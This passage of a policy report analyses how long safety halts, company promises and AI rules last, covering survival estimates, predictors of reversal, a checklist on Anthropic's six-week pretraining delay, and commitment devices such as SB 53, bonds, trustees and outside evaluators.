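| Cruise's driverless permits | Cars | Public order | 13 months+ | In force at closure | – |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Biology | Public order | 19 months+ | In force | – |
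| Bt brinjal in India | Crops | Public order | 17 years+ | In force | – |
| OpenAI, safeguards whatever rivals do | AI | Promise | 16 months | Partial | Pressure |
| Anthropic, promise to pause | AI | Promise | 2 years 5 months | Full | Pressure |
| Google, no AI weapons | AI | Promise | Over 6 years | Full | Pressure |
| Anthropic, limits on military use | AI | Promise | 11 months+ | In force | – |
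| Anthropic, level-3 protections | AI | Promise | 18 months+ | In force | – |
| H20 chips for China | AI | Executive rule | 3 months | Full | Pressure |
| AI diffusion rule | AI | Executive rule | 4 months | Full | Pressure |
| Chemical-plant rule | Industry | Executive rule | 5 months | Partial | Pressure |
| US executive order on AI | AI | Executive rule | 15 months | Full | Pressure |
| DNA research guidelines | Biology | Executive rule | 2 years | Partial | Evidence |
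| H200-class chips for China | AI | Executive rule | 3 years 3 months | Partial | Mixed |
| Passive restraints, 1977 | Cars | Executive rule | 4 years | Full | Mixed |
| Passive restraints, 1970 | Cars | Executive rule | 6 years | Full | Unclear |
| Extra leverage buffer | Finance | Executive rule | 11 years | Partial | Mixed |
| Leveraged-lending guidance | Finance | Executive rule | 12 years | Full | Mixed |
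| Virginia, facial recognition | AI | Statute | 1 year | Restricted | Mixed |
| New Orleans, facial recognition | AI | Ordinance | 19 months | Restricted | Pressure |
| Colorado's AI law | AI | Statute | 2 years | Partial | Pressure |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | AI | Statute | 2 years | Partial | Mixed |
| Swaps push-out | Finance | Statute | 4 years | Full | Pressure |
| $50 billion bank threshold | Finance | Statute | 8 years | Partial | Mixed |
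| British bonus cap | Finance | Statute | 10 years | Full | Mixed |
| Separation of banking and securities | Finance | Statute | 66 years | Full | Mixed |
| California's SB 53 | AI | Statute | 14 months+ | In force | – |
| EU bans on certain AI practices | AI | Statute | 2 years+ | In force | – |
| Boston, facial recognition | AI | Ordinance | 6 years+ | In force | – |
| San Francisco, facial recognition | AI | Ordinance | 7 years+ | In force | – |
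| US bar on edited embryos | Biology | Statute | 11 years+ | In force | – |
| EU bonus cap | Finance | Statute | 12 years+ | In force | – |
| Swiss GM moratorium | Crops | Popular vote, then statute | 21 years+ | In force | – |

The table excludes deposit insurance because it is mostly a benefit. It also excludes AI halts from August 2026 onwards that haven't clearly ended, because they have had little time to fail.

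When a company or government loosens a rule in stages, how long the rule lasted depends on which loosening counts as its end. If we counted to the first loosening instead of the main one, Anthropic's promise to pause would have lasted 13 months instead of 29, and the separation of banking and securities 54 years instead of 66.

Halts and rules ended for different reasons. Of the 19 halts that ended (company decisions, scientists' pledges and public orders), ten ended because of evidence and only two clearly because of pressure. Of the 21 rules (promises, executive rules and laws), ten ended under pressure and only one, the DNA guidelines, mainly because of evidence. The difference is probably real but smaller than it looks, because in several of the AI halts the company itself judged whether its new safeguards were good enough.

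### A survival estimate for AI rules

Twelve of the entries are government rules on AI that apply to more than one company. Governments at least partly reversed eight of them. The other four are California's SB 53, the EU's bans on certain practices, and the facial-recognition bans in Boston and San Francisco. Here is the survival formula applied to all twelve, counting every kind of reversal.

| Months since adoption | In force just before (n) | Reversed (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
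|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 92% |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 83% |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 75% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 66% |
| 19 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 56% |
| 24 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 38% |
| 39 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 25% |

Nine rules remain after the third reversal, but n is eight in the next row because SB 53 is only 14 months old and drops out of the count. The EU's bans drop out at 28 months. Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the fraction of the n rules not reversed in that row, so the estimate at 15 months is 75% × 7/8, or 66%.

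On this estimate, 38% of AI rules survive intact for two years. If only full reversals count, there are three (the executive order, the diffusion rule and the H20 block), and the two-year survival rate rises to 74%. Much of the disagreement over whether AI rules last could be about whether a delay or a new exception counts as a reversal.

Twelve cases is also a very small sample. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, the usual margin of error would put the two-year survival rate anywhere from about 9% to 66%. That range assumes the cases are independent, but they aren't, because one administration was responsible for four of the eight reversals.

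### Why this is not a base rate

The twelve rules are not a random sample. Journalists and law firms write about repeals, but they have no event to report when a rule stays in place. The four surviving rules are in the table mostly because they contrast usefully with something that failed.

Facial recognition shows how much this can matter. By Biometric Update's rough count, 23 American cities had banned police use of it by the end of 2021, and only three of those bans are among the twelve cases. If the other 20 had all survived, adding them would raise the two-year estimate from 38% to 78%. Some of the 20 have been repealed, so the correct figure for the larger group is lower, but it is probably much closer to 78% than to 38%.

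Among older decisions, the bias can run the other way, toward those that lasted. People remember the separation of banking and securities partly because it lasted 66 years, and have forgotten many 1930s rules that lasted two years. Among voluntary promises, as the climate targets showed, failures that got little attention are the hardest to find. Fixing these problems would take not more famous cases in the table but a full list of decisions, drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

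### Ranges for each kind of decision

The rate at which emergency halts are reversed varies by the type of halt. When a company or regulator's halt on a single product ends, it usually ends within two years, and often within a month for AI models. But many halts never end, and most medicines removed from the American market have stayed off it. The research pauses before 2025 all ended, having lasted between seven months and a little over three years. Halts on GM crops have lasted at least five years.

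The climate targets suggest that between a tenth and two-fifths of companies fail to keep voluntary promises by the deadline. The three AI promises that companies rewrote lasted from 16 months to over six years. The failure rate may well be higher for demanding AI promises than for climate targets, though this is a guess from a handful of companies, because every developer whose pause commitment the AI Safety Index criticised had weakened it within about three years.

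Presidents revoke about one in ten executive orders during the next term and between a quarter and a third eventually. An order that the other party has campaigned against is surely much more likely to be revoked soon after a change of government, though none of these studies measures this. Agency regulations are harder to undo than executive orders. The regulations in the table lasted from a few months to twelve years, but nobody has counted the ones that survived.

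Statutes last longest. Roughly four in five narrowly approved state policies were still in place in some form a century later, and Congress has passed fewer than a hundred major repeals since 1877. Laws are much more likely to lose some of their provisions than to be repealed outright, and on Ragusa's figures that risk is greatest about ten years after a law passes. Colorado and the EU weakened their AI laws two years after passing them.

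## What predicts whether a safety decision lasts?

Laws usually outlast executive orders and company promises, but legal form can't be the whole explanation. Colorado replaced its AI statute before it took effect, while Merck has kept Vioxx off the market for 22 years without any law requiring it. Political scientists and economists have proposed other predictors, and the cases already described suggest a few more. Researchers have tested only some of these on large samples. The evidence for the rest comes only from comparing pairs of cases that also differ in other ways.

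### Veto points

A veto point is a person or body whose consent is needed to undo a decision. More veto points should make a decision last longer, because any one of them can block a reversal.

The cap on bankers' bonuses comes close to an experiment, because Britain and the rest of the EU started with the same rule. The EU has kept the cap, and repealing it would take a proposal from the Commission and majorities in the Parliament and among the member governments. After Brexit, British ministers and regulators could drop the cap on their own, and they did. But Britain had also disliked the cap from the start, so the number of bodies that could block a repeal was not the only difference.

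The large counts also suggest that decisions last longer when they are harder to reverse, since presidents can revoke executive orders alone and orders disappear faster than laws. But orders and laws deal with different subjects. Zach Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums allows a fairer comparison, because some American states make it harder than others to get a measure onto the ballot or to pass it. He found little difference in repeal between these states. Repeal was slightly less common in states that require more than a simple majority, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

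Prohibition doesn't fit this theory well. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcohol from January 1920, and repealing it required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, yet it was repealed by December 1933. Opponents can also get around veto points without persuading anybody, as the banks' allies in Congress did when they attached the repeal of the swaps push-out rule to a spending bill that few members were willing to block.

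### Rivals who are not bound

A company that holds back alone loses business to rivals that don't, and the public gains little if those rivals do the dangerous thing anyway. A report summarised by Fudan University applied this argument to AI laboratories and proposed a joint pause, with checks that every laboratory had stopped.

Nobody has measured how competition affects whether safety decisions last across a large number of cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all referred to competitors when they weakened their safety promises, which suggests that competition may have played a part. But a company has a reason to blame its rivals, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have kept its promise without competition.

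Two sets of American financial rules make a better comparison. The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending applied to banks but not to the other lenders who took over much of the business, and two regulators have withdrawn it. The disclosure laws of 1933 and 1934 have lasted. They cover nearly every company that sells shares to the American public, so complying doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to more secretive competitors.

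Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, perhaps because the Pentagon was one of Anthropic's many customers.

### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

Safety rules often cost a few organised companies a lot and help a very large number of people slightly. The economist Mancur Olson explained why the larger group tends to lose. A company that stands to gain billions from a repeal will pay for lobbyists. Someone whose chance of dying in an accident is slightly lower because of the rule has little reason to spend an afternoon defending it, and may not know it exists.

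Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that policies with scattered beneficiaries and large short-term losses for particular groups are "pretty likely to run into sustainability trouble". The block on selling H20 chips to China threatened billions of dollars in sales at one company, Nvidia, and lasted three months. The American bar on edited embryos has lasted almost 11 years and blocks no company's finished product.

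Most safety rules have this pattern of costs and benefits, including many that survive. The pattern may explain why safety rules are fragile in general, but it is less useful for predicting which ones will fail. The large studies don't help much either. Freitas-Groff found that a policy's projected effect on state finances made no difference to how long the result of a vote mattered, but the projected effect measures how much money was involved, not who paid.

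The US requirement for airbags is still in force, even though carmakers fought compulsory airbags for most of two decades and the drivers who would benefit didn't know in advance that they would crash. By the time Congress passed the requirement in 1991, some carmakers were using airbags to sell cars, so the industry that bore the cost had less reason to want the rule repealed.

### Groups that depend on the decision

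The carmakers' change of position resembles what Patashnik thinks makes reforms last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he followed reforms in six policy areas after they became law. According to Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, they were meant to help the general public, often against the wishes of powerful interests, and most were later weakened or more or less destroyed. Politicians often left the law in place but adopted new policies that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls "smothering".

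He argues that a reform lasts when it changes who has a stake in the outcome and which institutions make the decisions. Airline deregulation, which ended government control of American fares and routes but not safety, did both. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had defended the old system. The airlines that had gained most from the old rules went bankrupt, and new ones appeared. Airlines also invested in route networks designed for the new market and would have lost money if the old rules had returned.

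The procurement reforms of the 1990s, which gave federal officials more freedom in choosing suppliers, changed less. They won over many officials and brought in some new suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a scandal than from encouraging officials to take sensible risks. Steve Kelman, who helped lead the reforms, found it hard to disagree with Patashnik's mixed verdict.

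Coate and Morris turned a similar idea into a formal theory in *Policy Persistence*. Once a policy exists, its beneficiaries do things that make it worth more to them, such as building a factory that depends on it. They will then fight harder to keep the policy than they would have fought to get it. A policy can survive this way even when an alternative would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

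The 1933 Banking Act introduced deposit insurance, which gained defenders and is still in force. The act also separated banking from the securities business, but that rule lost defenders and did not survive.

Safety restrictions are at a disadvantage here because nobody knows which people they have saved. Patashnik makes a similar point about public-health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. A restriction is more likely to last if it also gives somebody a more visible benefit, such as the "GM-free" reputation that Swiss farmers want to protect. But India's halt on Bt brinjal has lasted without an industry forming around it, because ministers find it easier to leave in place.

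### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff thinks this neglect explains most of the persistence he found. People care most about an issue around the time of the vote. Their interest then falls towards its usual level, and neither repealing a policy that passed nor reviving one that failed seems worth the trouble. Many policies therefore stay in force, or remain unadopted, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences", as he wrote in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

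He found few features that predicted which results lasted. The pattern was much the same whatever the policy's subject or political leaning. The main exceptions, news coverage and the number of people affected, fit his explanation. He found no evidence that policies change voters' minds or build up their own support over time.

Two American controls on AI chips fit this pattern. The diffusion rule was prominent and lasted four months, while the 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad got much less notice and was still in force in 2026. But the diffusion rule attracted attention partly because it restricted much more, so it may have been reversed because of its scope rather than its prominence.

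The swaps push-out rule, by contrast, was easier to repeal in December 2014 because few voters were thinking about derivatives, while banks still were.

### Can Patashnik and Freitas-Groff both be right?

Freitas-Groff studied all kinds of state ballot measures, and probably few of them had opponents with the money and motive to keep fighting for decades. Patashnik chose reforms that had beaten powerful opponents. A policy survives without a coalition if everyone loses interest in it, but it needs attentive defenders if the losers keep paying attention. The losers from restrictions on banks, chipmakers and AI developers usually do, so Patashnik is probably the better guide to those restrictions.

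The two also measured different outcomes. Freitas-Groff estimated how much difference winning the vote made decades later, not how hard the policy was to repeal. A very popular measure may be almost impossible to repeal, but if it had lost the first vote, it would probably have passed on a second attempt. Winning the first vote would then make little difference, so the measure wouldn't stand out in his results.

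Patashnik and Freitas-Groff seem to disagree about how often policies create their own support. Patashnik's cases show that it can happen, while Freitas-Groff's averages suggest that it usually doesn't. Some parts of the Affordable Care Act, the American health-care law of 2010, built support and others didn't. Its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, won over hospitals, insurers and many state governors, who helped to protect it. Congress repealed a tax on expensive health plans and abolished a board meant to hold down costs. Economists had expected these two measures to do the most to control spending, but few people could have named a personal benefit from them. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020), Patashnik and Kent Weaver use the same law to argue that analysts should ask beforehand whether a policy will strengthen or undermine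 its own support.

### A change of party

A new government has less reason to protect a law it voted against, and its supporters may want the law gone. The American evidence mostly supports this, according to the review in Brenner and Fazekas (2021), *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* Berry, Burden and Howell found that federal programmes were at greater risk after partisan control changed. Ragusa found that laws passed when one party held both Congress and the presidency were safer for the first few years but at greater risk in the long run. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, in Ragusa and Birkhead's data, Congress was more likely to repeal a law one party had passed alone than one with votes from both parties.

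Donald Trump immediately revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But Biden's limits on selling advanced chips to China had supporters in both parties, and Trump has only partly loosened them. Colorado replaced its AI law without a change of party, since the same governor signed both laws.

Brenner and Fazekas wanted to know whether careful preparation could protect a law from its makers' successors. They collected more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK had passed between 2006 and 2012, and recorded when parliaments amended them. Some of the laws had gone through an impact assessment, a formal study of a bill's likely effects. Parliaments first amended these laws at a rate 32% to 42% lower than the others, depending on which other factors the researchers took into account. For repeated amendments the difference was 28% to 49%. (The article prints the lower figure as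 38%, but its hazard ratio of 0.72 works out at 28%.)

Nearly all of this difference appeared after power passed between left and right. After such a change, parliaments amended assessed laws about 47% less often than unassessed ones, according to the study's figures for repeated amendments. When the same side stayed in power, the gap was about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

This doesn't show that an assessment protects a law, and Brenner and Fazekas don't claim that it does. Governments can skip the assessment for emergency measures, which probably need amending soon anyway. Parliaments also changed assessed laws about a quarter less often after power passed to the other side than when it didn't, and it's hard to see how an assessment would make a new government more willing to keep its opponents' laws. More likely, many of the assessed laws were technical ones that neither side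 wanted to fight over. The study also counts every amendment, including those that strengthen a law. Legislators postponed the main duties in the EU's AI Act even though it had a full impact assessment.

### Whether opponents can leave

People who dislike a decision can complain or walk out, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". Exit is a powerful threat when the people leaving would take something the decision-maker can't replace. OpenAI's directors gave in to this threat in four days, but Cruise's employees had nothing that California's regulator needed.

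There seem to be no statistics on what predicts whether a safety decision lasts. This would be hard to study for laws, because companies often threaten to leave a place but seldom do. The threat may work anyway, since legislators can't tell which companies mean it. Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law before anyone could find out whether technology companies would leave.

The families who wanted Elevidys back couldn't switch to another gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because no other was on sale. They could only speak up, and doing so helped get shipments restarted within a week.

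### Whether the decider can give way in part

A company or government that can only keep or drop a restriction will sometimes drop it under pressure, but one that can attach conditions can relieve the pressure and still keep part of the restriction. Having this option probably makes the original halt end sooner but makes a complete reversal less likely, so whether it helps a decision last depends on whether "last" means keeping the original halt or keeping some restriction. Of the 19 ended halts in the table of cases, 14 ended in restricted reinstatement, though the cases are not a random sample.

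Anthropic's first safety policy included a level-3 security standard that was easy to narrow. The company narrowed it in 2025 and has kept the rest. The policy also included a promise to stop training, which was harder to keep in part. Even with the exception Anthropic added in 2024, that promise could still have required a full stop, and the company gave it up in 2026.

Partial concessions can also undo a rule. The Fed raised its limit on banks' securities business in small steps until little of the rule was left to defend.

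### A checklist for Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November 2026 delay applies to its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training. The decision will have held if the company waits until January and does the security and alignment work it promised.

| Question | Anthropic's delay | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone else consent to ending it? | Nobody outside the company | Reversal |
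| Are rivals bound too? | No | Reversal |
| Do a few pay while many benefit? | Yes, Anthropic and its investors pay | Reversal |
| Does any group depend on it? | Perhaps staff who joined because of safety | Lasting, weakly |
| Could a change of party undo it? | No, it is a company's decision | Neither |
| Has attention faded? | Not yet | Unclear |
| Can opponents leave with something valuable? | Researchers could join a rival | Reversal, weakly |
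| Can the company adjust it? | Yes, it can extend the delay | Lasting |

Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that a safety decision will last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which argues that companies should not set the pace, points out that Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares and has told investors to expect an enormous market. After earlier slowdowns in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

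It is hard to tell whether public attention helps a safety decision last. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that prominent policies are more vulnerable to reversal, but embarrassment is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary promise, and breaking one is less embarrassing when the public isn't paying attention.

Anthropic has also made the delay somewhat harder to abandon. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. This is a small version of the investments Patashnik looks for, although managers could move the staff back. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If he is right, the company could lose some of them by breaking its promise. Customers have little reason to object, because the models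 they already use are unaffected. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, the company will extend the delay if the safety work is unfinished in January.

More rows point towards reversal than towards lasting, but adding them up would be misleading because most of these pressures build over months or years, and the delay has only weeks left. They are a greater threat to Anthropic's other new rule, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). That rule has no end date and will slow the company down with every new model. Anthropic has also called it an experiment, so it could drop the rule without admitting that it had broken a promise.

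## How could a safety commitment be built to last?

Anthropic could end its 14-day wait at any time, without outside approval or a penalty. A commitment device would make that harder. People have tried such devices in AI, mining, clothing, accounting and arms control, and all of them have weaknesses.

### Why people break promises they were right to make

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. The victim promises not to tell the police. But the kidnapper knows that the victim will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free, so the promise is no use to either of them. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

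Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in government policy in 1977. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. People will stay away if they believe this. But if they build houses anyway, the defences become worth the money and the government will build them. People can work this out in advance, so they build the houses. A sensible government could therefore make the announcement and later go back on it without having learned anything new about floods.

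A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model works the same way. The developer benefits early, when the promise attracts staff and reassures regulators. Most of the cost comes later, when the model is ready and rivals are selling theirs. By then the developer has reason to keep the promise only if

C < pF + T

Here C is the cost of complying, F is the penalty for breaking the promise, p is the chance of having to pay it, and T is the cost of losing trust.

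California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the fine F at up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. Suppose the framework requires a developer to hold a model back for 30 days, and each day costs it $10 million in lost profit, so C is $300 million. (The daily figure is invented, but OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion comes to more than $70 million a day.) Even if the maximum fine were certain, it would equal only the profit lost in 2 hours and 24 minutes of delay, so the company has reason to wait only if the loss of trust from breaking its word would cost it more than $299 million. If the chance of a fine were one in two, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to give the company reason to wait by itself.

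Legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million when they amended the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The original maximum would have equaled the cost of one day of delay. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a prosecutor might be able to count several, but would need 300 to match the cost of waiting.

Nearly all the pressure to comply therefore has to come from T. T could be large for a company that sells to banks and hospitals and recruits people who care about safety. But it is small if nobody finds out about the breach, if the company has a respectable explanation, or if its rivals have already broken similar promises.

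### SB 53 and Anthropic's two documents

The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law requires them to publish and follow a framework covering their danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and security (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification. They may not make materially false statements about whether they are following it or punish risk staff who report violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines under the law.

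Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) that the law makes the commitments in a company's framework legally binding, though it sets no minimum for what a company must commit to. A company that breaks a commitment can be fined up to $1 million, but it can avoid the fine by loosening its framework first and then following the looser version.

The computing threshold could become another gap, because a developer that trained a dangerous model below it would not be required to have a framework for that model. Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update them.

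Anthropic supported SB 53. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that would be enforceable under the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that only the vague promises can be enforced, not the detailed ones. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the document was easy to comply with. Gallagher is part of the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies, but readers can check her claims by comparing the two documents.

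When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it explained that its voluntary policy would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. "Catastrophic risk" also means different things in the two documents. Under SB 53, it can include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy is about existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

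A better defence than either of these is that lawyers will delete ambitious sentences if every one of them can lead to a lawsuit. A separate voluntary document lets a company aim for more than it is certain to achieve. This is a good reason to have two documents, but anyone who makes it has to accept Gallagher's main point, that the law protects only the less ambitious one. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Under its own arrangement, that protection covers only the compliance framework. The company did at least announce and explain the end of its promise to pause, so that change was not quiet.

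Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires more detail than California does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies that sign it must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", record how and why they changed them, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. A company would find it hard to justify loosening its safeguards while its rivals kept theirs, but if all of them loosened together, the state of the art would fall too.

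### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment lowers C, because a company loses much less by waiting if its competitors are waiting too.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known success. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. AI developers face no similar trade penalty for staying out of a safety agreement, and a rival's training runs are harder to check than a country's refrigerant production.

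In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model only in rare situations. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund like the second promise because it could lead companies to compete to improve their safeguards.

They also point out that the old policy started with strict safeguards and let Anthropic loosen them if rivals were lax, while the new one starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are strict. The two policies would have much the same effect if each company knew what the others were doing. When nobody is sure, the strict safeguards stay in place under the old policy, and the looser ones stay under the new. Since AI companies keep so much secret, the starting point may matter more than the condition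 for changing it.

### Notice periods and trustees

SB 53 allows a company up to 30 days after changing its framework to explain the change publicly. A notice period would require the company to announce the change first and wait before acting on it. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. If changes to the standard had to be announced 90 days before taking effect, the company would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release, or announce the change in February and defend it for three months.

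The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country to give three months' notice before it leaves. The notice period allows time for negotiation, but the treaty has no way to make a country stay. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left, after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

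A stronger safeguard is to give an outsider a veto over changes. METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Several companies have an internal committee, an executive or the board review or approve changes, and others promise only to keep the document up to date. In the passages METR quotes, no company gives an outsider a veto.

Anthropic comes closest with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising in stages to a majority. In theory, trustees who disliked a decision could eventually replace the directors who made it.

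However, the trust has little direct power over the safety policy. The board must consult it about changes but does not need its consent, so the trustees could not have vetoed the end of the promise to pause. They have a veto only when Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk that rivals already create. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Extending that veto to any loosening of the policy would be simple.

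The trust also has limits that such a change wouldn't remove. When Anthropic created the trust, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. OpenAI's directors had more direct control over their company than these trustees have over Anthropic, and they still gave way when the staff threatened to leave.

### Contracts and bonds

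On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them clothing workers. Western clothing brands had been inspecting Bangladeshi factories under voluntary codes for years. Within weeks of the collapse, brands and two international union federations signed a five-year contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

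Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. The brands had to help factories find the money for repairs and stop buying from those that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and then ask a court to enforce the result. The unions brought two cases in 2016. Both ended in settlements, and in one the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

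The contract gave unions the legal standing to act on a breach, and they had a reason to look for one because they represented the people in the buildings. Brands and unions have since renewed the agreement and extended it to Pakistan. Walmart and Gap, which objected to the legal liability, set up a rival programme with weaker enforcement, and it closed after its planned five years. This is some evidence that binding contracts help commitments last, but it also shows that they can drive away large companies that would sign a weaker agreement.

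The accord's weak point was the Bangladeshi state, which hadn't signed it. A court ordered the accord's Dhaka office to close in 2018. After a negotiated delay, a local body took over the inspections in 2020. Its board included factory owners as well as the brands and unions.

An AI developer could sign a similar contract, but it isn't obvious with whom. A dangerous model would put the general public at risk, and the public has no union. A customer could sue but might prefer to have the new model. A nonprofit would need enough money to fight one of the world's richest companies in court. Rivals could sign with one another, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products might break competition law.

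A bond avoids some of this by collecting the money first. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they start a surface mine, and they get it back after they restore the land. If they don't restore it, the government uses the money to do the work. The system failed where states let big companies guarantee the cost on the strength of their own finances alone. Those guarantees lost value when several of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

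A bond of more than $300 million would make waiting 30 days worthwhile for the developer in the example above, even if nobody cared about its reputation. An independent party would have to hold the money and decide when the company had forfeited it. The bond would also have to grow with the company's revenue, or it would soon be trivial. No leading developer seems to have offered such a bond.

### Outside standards and outside evaluators

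Most AI companies write their own safety rules and then judge whether they have followed them, an arrangement that led to the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Gallagher suggests copying the system used in accounting, where the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for American companies under the oversight of a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, under which governments would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out how companies should meet them.

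But FASB itself has given in to political pressure. In 1993 it proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as an expense. Technology companies lobbied hard against the proposal, and the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to back down. The board settled for requiring companies to disclose the expense. It imposed the original rule in 2004, after the Enron scandal had made aggressive accounting harder to defend. By then Congress had also given the board a guaranteed income from fees on companies, so it no longer depended on voluntary contributions. A body that sets AI standards would need guaranteed funding from the start.

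Outside evaluators make it more likely that someone discovers a broken promise. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators the company has promised to let in will come from several organisations, verify its safety practices and report incidents.

When METR had this kind of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it had kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. These terms are useful because they let readers know what they are taking on trust. But a company that grants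 access voluntarily can also decide not to grant it again.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace some of these invitations with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
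|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to stop a company from going back on a promise. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and the company couldn't send the evaluators away. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which could raise F far above $1 million.

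Its timetable is a serious weakness. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Colorado, the EU and the Commerce Department all weakened AI rules after adopting them but before enforcing them. Officials would also have to choose to set the limits on growth, so a later administration could loosen them without asking Congress. The draft does have a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and laws that pass with votes from both parties tend to be safer from repeal.

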